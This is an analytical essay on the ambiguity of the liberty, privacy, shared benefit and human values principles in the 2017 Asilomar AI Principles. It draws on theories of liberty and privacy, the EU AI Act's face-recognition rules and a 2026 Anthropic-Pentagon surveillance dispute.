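# The ambiguity of liberty, privacy, shared benefit and human values in the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

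## The principles, how they were agreed, and four ways wording can be unclear

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. They came out of a January 2017 conference at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The conference was held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. At least 90% of the participants backed each statement. Five of the 23 concern human values, personal privacy, liberty, shared benefit and shared prosperity. A libertarian and a socialist could both sign all five and might still not have agreed to the same thing, because it is far from obvious what several of the words mean.

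The list has no legal force. California's legislature endorsed it unanimously in August 2018, but the organisers acknowledged that the principles establish no enforceable policies or regulations, even as they celebrated the vote in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says they initially hoped the list would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

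In February 1975, about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to set the terms for research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) treats the 2017 meeting as a successor to that one, in which the people developing a technology again wrote its first rules. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) is a separate text from a different conference at the same place.

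### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its 23 principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, under "Research Issues", deal with the aims, funding and culture of AI research. Principles 6 to 18, under "Ethics and Values", range from safety and transparency to autonomous weapons. Principles 19 to 23, under "Longer-term Issues", concern very powerful future systems. The principles on values, privacy, liberty and sharing are numbers 11 to 15, in the middle group.

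Principle 11, Human Values, covers both the design and the operation of AI: "AI systems should be designed and operated so as to be compatible with ideals ..."

Principle 12, Personal Privacy, consists of a right followed by a reason for it: "People should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate ..."

Principle 13, Liberty and Privacy, is a prohibition: "The application of AI to personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's real or ..." The other four use "should" rather than the stronger "must". In the whole list, only two more principles use "must", number 21 on planning for catastrophic risks and number 22 on systems that improve or copy themselves. The text contains no explanation of how the two words differ in force.

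Principle 14, Shared Benefit, is the shortest of the five: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."

Principle 15, Shared Prosperity, is about wealth rather than benefit in general. It reads, "The economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly ..."

Principles 10 and 23 are also relevant. Under Principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be confident the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as they run. Under Principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the good of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

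Principle 2 calls for funding for research on "thorny questions", including "What set of values should AI be aligned with" and how automation can increase prosperity while people keep their resources and sense of purpose. The drafters thus listed as open research some of the questions that Principles 10, 11 and 15 depend on.

### From a long list to a vote

Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from the organisers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by reviewing existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They compiled a long list of the reports' views on how society should manage the technology. Before any attendee had seen a draft, they reduced this list to a set of principles by looking for overlap and ways to simplify.

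The organisers then surveyed the attendees, asking for improvements and further principles. They took a heavily revised list to the conference in California.

The conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to midday on Sunday 8 January, straight after a workshop for researchers with grants from the Institute. The timetable in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) shows two-hour breakout sessions after lunch on Friday and Saturday. Small breakout groups wrote detailed comments on the principles, improved some of them and added several new ones. In several cases they also produced competing versions of the same principle. A final survey, sent to everyone at the conference, then measured support for each version. The published list contains the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

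That account has limits as evidence. The Institute has evidently revised it, because the February 2017 newsletter quotes sentences about the process that are no longer in the post, and the current text, still dated 18 January 2017, describes the principles as having "since become" influential. The account also contains no vote tallies or losing versions, so a reader cannot tell whether a competing version of Principle 13 left out the word "perceived", or whether somebody proposed a Principle 15 that named a tax. The conference's etiquette discouraged attendees from reporting who said what, which may partly explain these omissions.

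In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger who attended calls most of the draft principles "generic platitudes". The example given is the belief that AI's benefits should go to everybody, which is close to what became Principles 14 and 15. The blogger's table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, debated the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and reached what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables said that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotionally invested. By one report, certain tables "did everything short of come to blows".

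This account is second-hand and partly a joke, but Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious before a high level of consensus emerged. People don't usually come close to fighting over a platitude, so either the disputed principles sounded less bland than the example, or some participants saw that a bland sentence could commit them to something. The surviving record doesn't show which explanation is right.

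Under the 90% rule, if 146 people voted, a principle would need 132 supporters and could pass with 14 opposed. The organisers applied the rule to each principle separately, so it does not show that 90% of the participants accepted the whole list. It also does not show whether those who voted yes understood a principle in the same way.

### Who agreed to what

Published attendance figures differ widely. The figure of 146 used here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), which gives it in both a table of statistics and the description of the event. Kumar (2018), writing for the organisers in *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, gave a looser figure of "over 200" thinkers, which may include people at the workshop before the conference. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000.

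The figure of over 1,000 attendees cannot be right. The names Conn printed beneath the group photograph, together with those of attendees missing from the picture, total just under 160, including staff. The higher figure seems to come from confusing attendees with the people who signed the principles afterwards, who included more than 1,200 AI researchers by the end of 2017. The organisers' figure of 146 is the best available.

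Participants and signatories agreed to different things. Participants attended the conference in January 2017 and could vote on the wording of each principle, sometimes choosing between versions. Signatories endorsed the finished text and had to accept all 23 principles or none. Some people were both, but the physicist Stephen Hawking, probably the most famous signatory, does not appear on the list of attendees.

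The participants came by invitation. They included Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union; Elon Musk, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt from the technology industry; the economist Jeffrey Sachs; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their professions varied widely, and their politics probably did too. Their geographic range was narrower, which matters for a text about "human values" and "all of humanity". According to Slate Star Codex, the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and they realised during the conference that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

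The principles gathered signatures quickly at first, then more slowly. Shortly after publication, Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 endorsers, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. By August 2018 the organisers had more than 3,800. The latest count is 5,720, given on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page and above the text of the principles. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, divides that total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The California State Assembly's *ACR 96*, an analysis of a resolution supporting the principles, gives similar figures of almost 1,800 researchers and almost 4,000 others.

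Lower figures circulate partly because the page with the principles still shows an old count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. The current count is about 39 signatories for every participant, so nearly all the signatories had no chance to change the wording.

### Four ways to be unclear

Complaints about the wording began almost at once. Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, observed that many of the terms have no clear definition and can be understood in various ways. Blue and Hogan call many of the principles vague and inconsistent. Both complaints have some merit, but "vague" and "undefined" cover several defects, each needing its own remedy.

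Ambiguity is the most familiar of the four. A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" can mean a place for money or the side of a river. A sentence can be ambiguous even when none of its words are. The phrase "AI technologies" in Principle 14 is clear by itself, but the principle can mean that each AI technology should benefit as many people as possible, or that AI technologies taken together should. Plural subjects in English often create this ambiguity. For example, "the neighbours bought a car" can mean that they bought one each or one between them.

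A vague word, by contrast, has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Principle 10 applies to "highly autonomous" systems. A group of software agents that runs a company's purchasing for months without asking anyone is highly autonomous, and a spam filter is not. A car that drives itself on motorways but hands back control in heavy rain is a borderline case. Someone could know everything about the car and about English and still be unable to say whether it is highly autonomous, because usage never settled the question. To remove the borderline case, a drafter has to draw a line, which will be somewhat arbitrary wherever it goes.

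Some wording is unclear because it has a missing specification, meaning that it omits something a person would need in order to apply it. Under Principle 15, the prosperity that AI creates "should be shared", but the principle doesn't specify who must share it. The duty might fall on the companies that earn the money, their shareholders, the governments that tax them, or nobody in particular. Defining "shared" would not help, because every reader already understands the word. Other common omissions are who decides and what to compare the outcome with. For instance, someone who asks whether an application of AI has curtailed a person's liberty needs to know what that liberty was before, or would have been without the application.

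The last defect differs from the others because good drafting cannot fix it. Principle 13 protects "liberty", and people have argued for centuries about what liberty is. They disagree about what should count as liberty, not just about borderline cases, and the disagreement doesn't come from confusion about the language.

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie gave such concepts their standard description in a 1956 paper, "Essentially Contested Concepts". His examples included art, democracy and social justice. Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport in which each team has its own style of play. The championship belongs to whichever team plays best, and no match settles it for good. One team's supporters prize speed, another's spin, and each group insists that its own side are the true champions. The supporters all mean the same distinction by "champions" but will never agree on which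 team holds it.

Gallie drew several conditions from this. People must use the concept to praise something. What they praise must be complex, so that different users can rank its parts differently, and open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others dispute its usage. Two further conditions separate a real contest from confusion. The rivals must trace their usage to a common model, and their competition must plausibly sustain or improve on that model's achievement.

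Liberty easily meets the first group of conditions. It is less clear that it meets the condition of a common model, because a libertarian and a socialist do not obviously look back to the same example of a free society. Dropping that condition does not change what matters for reading Principle 13, which is that the dispute over liberty is about values and clarification will not end it.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the distinction between a concept and a conception familiar. People share a concept when they use a word for the same role, and they hold different conceptions when they disagree about what fills that role. The concept of liberty is, roughly, that a person can live as they choose without certain kinds of obstacle, and conceptions of liberty differ over which obstacles count.

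The pair of terms also shows how a contested concept differs from an ambiguous word. Once two people realize that one of them meant a river bank and the other a financial one, their misunderstanding is over. Realizing that they hold different conceptions of liberty only clarifies what they are arguing about, and neither will give up the word.

A phrase can have several of these defects at once. In Principle 13, "unreasonably" is vague, since some curtailments of liberty are neither clearly reasonable nor clearly unreasonable. It also lacks a specification, since the text does not identify whose judgement of reasonableness counts. And people disagree about what liberty itself is. An agreed list of borderline cases would help with the vagueness but would not solve the other two problems.

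### When two readings are incompatible

A reading is one definite meaning that the words of a principle allow. Most readings of a principle differ only in phrasing, which is no reason to think that two people who accepted the principle accepted different things. The difference matters when two readings are incompatible, meaning that at least one case satisfies one of them and violates the other.

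Each reading divides all possible cases into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Two readings are incompatible if even one case satisfies one and violates the other. Otherwise, they are the same reading for every practical purpose.

The two readings of Principle 14 are incompatible, because they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Suppose a firm has written a tutoring program that it could supply to every school in the country at no extra cost, but it licenses the program to only one district. Every other district already has an equally good program from another supplier, free of charge. If the principle means that each AI technology should benefit as many people as possible, the firm has violated it, because its program helps far fewer pupils than it could. If it means that AI technologies together should benefit as many people as possible, the principle is satisfied,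 at least for tutoring, because every pupil in the country has a tutor.

A case can also satisfy the first reading and violate the second. Suppose there are only two firms, each able to serve half of the country's pupils, and both serve the same half. Each program reaches as many pupils as it can, which satisfies the first reading. But together the programs leave out half of the pupils when they could have reached everyone, which violates the second. Neither reading is simply a stricter form of the other, so someone who wanted to be safe could not just choose the more demanding one.

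Two readings are incompatible, in this sense, if there is at least one possible case, real or invented, where they lead to different verdicts and somebody judging it must choose between them. It may still be possible to comply with both, as the first firm could have done by offering its program to every school. How much the difference matters depends partly on how realistic the case is. A difference over an ordinary business contract matters far more than one that arises only in an outlandish story.

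Vagueness complicates the test a little. If one reader takes "highly autonomous" to mean running for a day without human approval and another takes it to mean a week, a system that runs for three days falls under Principle 10 for the first reader but not for the second. Strictly speaking, these readings are incompatible under the test, as are any two different cut-offs for a vague word. But the three-day system is a borderline case of a single idea, and the two readers will agree about almost every other case. The tutoring firm is different because it is a clear violation on one reading and clearly innocent on the other.

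The same test applies to a missing specification once a reader fills it in. Two readers who both understand "should be shared" may still disagree about who must do the sharing, with one assuming the company and the other the state. A company that pays its taxes in full and gives away nothing more has failed in its duty under Principle 15 on the first reading, but has no such duty on the second.

General wording is not necessarily ambiguous. "People" in Principle 12 covers both a schoolchild in Lagos and a retired judge in Oslo, but it has one meaning. Similarly, the statement that every even number above two is the product of two smaller numbers covers infinitely many cases and is still precise. Linguists can distinguish generality from ambiguity by testing whether a single use of a word can cover different things, which an ambiguous word generally can't do across its separate meanings. "Ana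 has a child and so does Ben" is fine if Ana has a daughter and Ben has a son, because "child" is general. "Ana went to the bank and so did Ben" sounds odd if Ana went to deposit a cheque and Ben went to fish, because "bank" is ambiguous.

Different ways of satisfying a principle can also be mistaken for different meanings. A program that reads X-rays and one that translates letters benefit people differently, but that does not by itself give "benefit" in Principle 14 two meanings. An instruction to keep warm likewise has one meaning, whether someone follows it by putting on a coat or by lighting the stove. To show that a principle has two meanings, a critic has to produce a case, like the tutoring example, in which someone complies on one reading and fails on the other.

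By that standard, much of the early criticism was incomplete. It showed that the wording was open, because terms were undefined or philosophers had long debated them. Anthony Aguirre, one of the Institute's founders, conceded that the word "beneficial" in Principle 1 was open in this way, and regarded that as a strength. To find out whether supporters of the same sentence had accepted incompatible things, we have to examine particular words and cases.

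## Liberty: what counts as curtailing it unreasonably

Under Principle 13, the application of AI to personal data must not "unreasonably curtail people's real or ...". "Liberty", "unreasonably" and "real or perceived" can each be read in incompatible ways, and the organisers did little to choose between them. The Future of Life Institute later listed a series of articles on the principles. One title concerns privacy in the era of big data, but no title mentions liberty.

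### What liberty is

In a hypothetical case, a government has bought location and browsing records for every adult in the country and used software to turn them into a file on each person, showing where they sleep, whom they meet and what they read. No official has used a file against anybody, and the transport ministry uses the totals to plan night buses.

Principle 13 covers only the "application of AI to personal data", so it matters that the software has already run. The principle doesn't cover a system that is switched off, however much people fear it.

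The most familiar idea of liberty is freedom from interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". People are free in this sense to the extent that nobody else stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. On that view, the government has curtailed nothing so far, because everyone can still go to the same meetings and read the same websites.

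On some accounts of negative liberty, the government's record-keeping can reduce a citizen's liberty. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count combinations of actions as well as single ones, and they consider how likely future interference is. A citizen can still attend an opposition rally, but can no longer attend without leaving a record. If officials will probably punish people who went, the citizen has also lost the option of attending and keeping a government job. The size of the loss depends on how likely interference is, so a government that would almost certainly never open the files has taken away very little.

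Berlin's other concept, positive liberty, is self-mastery, or acting on one's own reasons rather than as somebody else's instrument. Many later writers took it to mean the power to act. On their view, a person is free to do something only if they have whatever money, health or transport it takes. Berlin disagreed, because he thought that mere inability was not a lack of political freedom. But the view is common, and if it is right, the files may have increased liberty, because a cleaner without a car can now reach a night job across town.

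Both of Berlin's ideas of liberty appear in AI guidelines, so the difference between them matters in practice when reading Principle 13. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Freedom and Autonomy* quotes a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which found that some documents treat autonomy as a positive freedom, such as the freedom to flourish, while others focus on negative freedom.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defended another idea of liberty, freedom from domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even without using it. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still lives by the master's permission and has to keep the master in a good mood. If officials can open the files whenever they like, everyone in the country is in a milder version of that position, and has been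 since the software first ran.

Pettit argues that power dominates people only when they have no proper control over it. This is his reply to the objection that nobody would ever count as free, because any state strong enough to keep order could also abuse its strength. Requiring a judge to approve each search, having parliament inspect a log and giving people a right to challenge the result could therefore change whether they count as free, even if the software and files stayed the same.

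The Chinese legal scholar Yang (杨) makes a related argument about AI and personal information in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构*. Yang argues that these technologies change who has power over whom in a democracy, and so weaken the justification for coercive force. Yang also rejects the defence that the change is harmless because its results are good. Someone who measures liberty by the power to act might say the same about the night buses in their defence.

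So the same files leave liberty almost untouched, increase it or curtail it, depending on how a reader defines liberty. Participants who voted for Principle 13 with liberty as freedom from interference in mind accepted different limits on governments from those who were thinking of freedom from domination.

### How much is unreasonable

Two people who agree on what liberty means can still disagree about what counts as curtailing it "unreasonably". The word implies that some curtailments are acceptable but provides no way to tell which.

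Suppose a city wants to catch pickpockets at its main station. Cameras would compare every passing face with photographs of 200 known thieves. Passengers would pass the cameras ten million times a year. The system would cost €1 million a year and prevent thefts worth €3 million. In a survey, passengers value the loss of anonymity at ten cents per passage, or €1 million a year.

On a cost-benefit reading, a curtailment is reasonable if its benefits exceed its costs. Here they do so by €1 million, so the city complies with Principle 13. The calculation depends heavily on the ten cents, which passengers may have made up on the spot. It also leaves out how the costs are distributed, so the total could stay the same even if nearly all the false alarms involved passengers from one ethnic group.

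Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test instead. A judge usually takes it in four steps:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Preventing theft is one.
2. Does the measure help to achieve that aim? It does, because thefts fall.
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well? Suppose extra platform staff would prevent the same thefts for €2.5 million a year without scanning anyone. The cameras may then fail. Courts differ over how much extra expense a government must bear to spare people's rights, so the €1.5 million difference could still save them.
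4. Is the gain worth the intrusion? Even with no alternative available, a judge might find that stolen wallets don't justify scanning millions of innocent faces.

The economist and the judge can easily disagree at the third step. Extra staff would bring the city a net benefit of only €0.5 million, half as much as the cameras, so the economist still chooses the cameras.

A third approach is a fixed prohibition, which treats certain practices as always unreasonable. The principle can't be read as banning every curtailment of liberty, since "unreasonably" would then be redundant, but it can be read as banning particular practices, such as live face recognition in public places. On that reading, the city violates the principle even if the benefits of its cameras outweigh the harms. It would also violate the principle by switching on the cameras for an hour to find a kidnapped child, which the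 other two methods would very probably permit. Supporters of fixed prohibitions accept such cases so that they don't have to trust officials to weigh the benefits and harms.

In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) object that Principle 13 lets AI restrict human rights as long as it does not do so "unreasonably". They would allow even a partial restriction of privacy or data protection only in cases of "existential hardship". They also point out that the principles are full of undefined legal terms, and ask who has the right to define them.

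The complaint is right about the wording but proves less than it seems to, because human rights law also permits restrictions. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life when the law provides for it and a democratic society needs it for purposes such as preventing crime. The Federation's own rule has a much narrower exception, which might cover a kidnapping but would not cover pickpocketing. The Federation and the drafters disagree about how strong the justification for a restriction must be, and Principle 13 does not set a threshold.

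Rehbein, who also worked on the Federation's paper, makes a stronger version of the complaint in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, arguing that in a democracy only courts may restrict liberties, and only under strict conditions. This addresses a gap in Principle 13, which does not specify whose judgement of reasonableness counts. On Rehbein's view, a company has no authority to decide whether its own tracking is reasonable, even if it sincerely and correctly believes that it is.

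Rehbein gives three possible German equivalents of "unreasonably": *unvernünftig* (irrational), *unangemessen* (inappropriate) and *übertrieben* (excessive). The published German version uses *unangemessen*. German lawyers call the last step of the proportionality test *Angemessenheit*, so they could easily find that test in the principle, while an American reader might think of a cost-benefit calculation.

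The Chinese wording appears weaker. A bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's text on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website uses 无理由地剥夺, literally "deprive without reason", where the usual Chinese for "unreasonably" would be 不合理地. An insurer that records every journey its customers make, to cut its claims by 1%, may be acting unreasonably, but it has a reason. "Deprive" is also stronger than "curtail", so the Chinese sentence covers fewer cases. A charitable reader could take "reason" to mean "good reason", which would remove most of the difference.

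The same sentence appears in *人工智能的伦理和价值观*, a repost on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN. Both copies misprint 允许 ("permit") as 充许, so they almost certainly share a source, and the second adds little evidence. Neither is the Institute's own Chinese page, so the weaker wording may not be official.

### Real or perceived

The phrase "real or perceived" extends the principle to cover what people think AI does to them as well as what it actually does. People can lose liberty without noticing, or believe they have lost it when they haven't. In the table below, surveillance itself counts as a loss of real liberty, which someone who sees only interference as a loss of liberty would dispute.

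| | People believe that someone is watching | People believe that nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is analysing their data** | A live face-recognition camera with a sign: real and perceived liberty both fall | Covert analysis of phone records: only real liberty falls |
| **AI is not analysing their data** | A dead camera under a sign that announces face recognition: only perceived liberty falls | An ordinary street without cameras: neither falls |

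The dead camera makes people behave as if somebody were watching, which is presumably why the drafters wanted to protect perceived liberty. But it applies no AI to any data, so on a literal reading Principle 13 does not cover it. The word "perceived" therefore makes a difference only where a real application frightens people more than it restricts them. For example, a bank might run software that checks payments for fraud while its customers wrongly believe that it also scores their politics.

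Counting perceived liberty causes a worse problem when surveillance is covert. Suppose a court has approved a police programme that analyses phone records, and the police must decide whether to announce it. If they do, some people will stop visiting a mosque or calling a drugs helpline, and their perceived liberty will fall. If the police keep quiet, people will feel as free as before. An official trying to minimise the total loss of real and perceived liberty would therefore have a reason to hide the programme. A journalist who exposed it would reduce perceived liberty even though the surveillance had not increased.

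The word "perceived" favors keeping surveillance secret, since people who don't know about it won't feel less free. Probably few participants wanted this. Covert surveillance can still violate the principle by curtailing real liberty, particularly if liberty means freedom from domination, because people cannot control a power they don't know about. A rewrite that left only one reading could drop "perceived" and require operators to tell people how AI uses their data, though people would then have less peace of mind.

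### Evidence that people change their behaviour

Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activities for fear of attention or punishment. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study, "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use", tested for this effect after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

Penney tracked traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. Monthly views climbed to about 3 million just before June 2013, then fell back to about 2.2 million within two months. The overall decline was around 20%, and the earlier upward trend did not return.

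This design is useful for Principle 13 because the surveillance was already running before June 2013, when the public's belief about it changed abruptly. The study therefore comes close to measuring a loss of perceived liberty by itself. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had raised interest in terrorism, and part of the fall may just be that interest fading. Page counts also can't show who stopped reading or why. Sören Preibusch, who studied internet behaviour after the same disclosures, found in 2015 that people's interest in protecting their privacy rose only briefly.

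Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose at random who gets watched and how. In a 2024 article in *Communications Psychology*, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported four experiments with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In the second and third, participants generated ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In three of the four experiments, participants felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human.

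Schlund and Zitek asked people directly how free they felt, so their results are closer to the wording of Principle 13 than Penney's data. In their largest experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre, and they reported a smaller loss of autonomy when the algorithm was described as a tool for their development rather than for evaluating them. A manager could therefore restore some perceived liberty with a better explanation, without changing the monitoring. However, the tasks were short and did not involve the police, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to state surveillance.

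Someone who thinks of liberty as non-interference can accept all these findings and still deny that anyone lost real liberty, because nobody blocked the article on car bombs. On that view, Principle 13 covers the lost page views only because it mentions "perceived" liberty.

### Face recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has several pages of conditions where the Asilomar principle has only the word "unreasonably". Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Such systems recognise people from a distance as they pass, usually by their faces.

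There are three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also act against a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist threat, and look for suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

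Ordinary pickpocketing is not on the list of crimes, so the city could not run its station cameras to catch thieves, even with a net benefit of €1 million, but its police could use them to look for the kidnapped child. The Act thus combines a fixed prohibition with exceptions that work much like a proportionality test, and someone who held strictly to either reading would object to part of it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on real-time identification without these exceptions, while the member states' governments wanted to keep some police use. Both could have said in good faith that they opposed unreasonable curtailments of liberty.

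The prohibition covers use but not ownership, so police can install the cameras and hold the software ready. People who care only about interference would see no loss of liberty in this. People worried about domination would see one unless the approval rule really binds the police. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an intelligence agency's files on every adult if the agency held them only for those purposes.

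Perceived liberty also bears on the AI Act's distinction between "real-time" and later identification. In March 2025, shortly before Budapest's Pride march, Hungary's parliament extended police use of face recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned assembly. One legal question was whether police would match faces on the spot or afterwards, because the Act treats later identification as high-risk rather than prohibiting it, and its high-risk rules take effect later than its prohibitions. Someone deciding whether to march has little reason to care whether police will identify them during the march or afterwards.

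### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over military contracts raised the question of who decides what is reasonable. Anthropic had supplied its Claude AI models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

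Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei argued that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

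The Department held that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, set the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the Department. In a statement in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesperson Sean Parnell denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and said such surveillance was illegal.

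Anthropic refused the new terms, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal to authorise the two uses. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different statute, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

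The appeals court divided two to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The two rulings were about the government's power to blacklist a supplier and did not settle when surveillance becomes unreasonable.

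Both sides could endorse Principle 13 without changing their positions. The Department could say that Congress and the courts have already decided which curtailments of liberty are unreasonable, and that it obeys them. Anthropic could say that some curtailments are unreasonable even though the law still permits them. If a programme that bought commercial records and used AI to profile every American were lawful, as Amodei believes the purchases are, it would satisfy the Department's reading of the principle and violate Anthropic's.

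The quarrel doesn't prove that the Department wanted such a programme. Hegseth's remark about veto power suggests that he objected to suppliers setting any conditions. If Parnell was right that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, the two sides might agree about every actual case and disagree only about who should make the final decision.

Neither side's terms fully satisfy Pettit's idea of liberty. Americans would depend on officials to interpret old laws with restraint under the Department's terms, and on a private contract that Anthropic could renegotiate and Americans could not themselves enforce under the company's. The California court noted that Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the Department used its models.

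The two sides hardly differed on foreign intelligence. Principle 13 protects "people", but both sides were arguing about Americans. Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and Anthropic's policy for the Department already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. Such work can also curtail the liberty of a Lagos resident whose phone records end up in an American database. Either both sides consider that curtailment reasonable, or they read "people" to mean Americans.

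## Privacy: which data a person has the right to control

Principle 13 limits what others may do with AI and personal data, while Principle 12 gives people a right "to access, manage and control the data they generate", because AI systems have the power to analyse and use that data. Although Principle 12 is titled "Personal Privacy", it covers only data, so a neighbour who watches a bedroom through binoculars does not violate it. Even for data, it is unclear which data people "generate" and what it means to control it.

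### Three accounts of privacy

The wording fits an account of privacy as control over information. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, gave the classic version in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defines privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. On this account, someone who chooses to post their medical history online has lost no privacy.

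Ruth Gavison, an Israeli legal scholar, disagreed in "Privacy and the Limits of Law" (1980), where she described privacy as limited access to a person. People have privacy to the extent that others don't know about them, don't pay attention to them and can't get physically near them. By that measure, the person who posted their medical history has lost a great deal of privacy, even though they chose to post it.

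The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004). People share information in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a school, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects that a specialist may hear of it but an employer will not. Nissenbaum judges whether a flow of information respects privacy by whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A flow that breaks the norms of its setting is suspect, but a new practice can be justified if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old one.

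These accounts conflict in ordinary cases. When a hospital doctor sends a scan to a colleague without asking the patient, the patient loses some control and one more person knows about the illness, but this passes Nissenbaum's test because hospitals normally work that way. Now suppose the patient ticks a box under forty pages of terms, and a fitness app sells their heart data to a life insurer. If the tick counts as a choice, the patient has exercised control, but the sale probably fails Nissenbaum's test because people don't expect a fitness app to share their data with an insurer.

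Principle 12 gives too little protection to someone who cares about limiting access to personal data, because people can use a right of control to give their privacy away.

### The data people generate

Petra tracks her runs with an app on her phone and watch. She types in her age and weight, and the watch records her route and heart rate. A model compares her heartbeat with those of other users and infers that she probably has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke. After a Sunday run, she types a note that her friend Tom had to stop because of his knee.

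On a narrow reading, people generate only the data they knowingly enter. A broader reading also includes data their activity produces, even if a sensor records it. On the broadest reading, "the data they generate" loosely means "data about them". The table shows who would have the right to control each item.

| Data in the app | Data people enter | Data people enter or their activity produces | All data about people |
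|---|---|---|---|
| Petra's age and weight | Petra | Petra | Petra |
| Her route and heart rate | Nobody | Petra | Petra |
| Her probable illness | Nobody | Nobody | Petra |
| The note about Tom's knee | Petra | Petra | Tom |

If Tom wants the app to delete the note about him and Petra wants to keep it, whose wish prevails depends on which reading of the principle applies. The broadest reading therefore doesn't simply give everyone more control.

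The inferred illness is the most important case. Grammatically, "that data" in the principle is the data AI systems analyse, so the right covers this data, and the principle doesn't mention the results of the analysis. But most of the danger is in the results. An insurer can learn little from a list of heartbeats, but it could raise Petra's premium if the analysis shows a probable heart condition.

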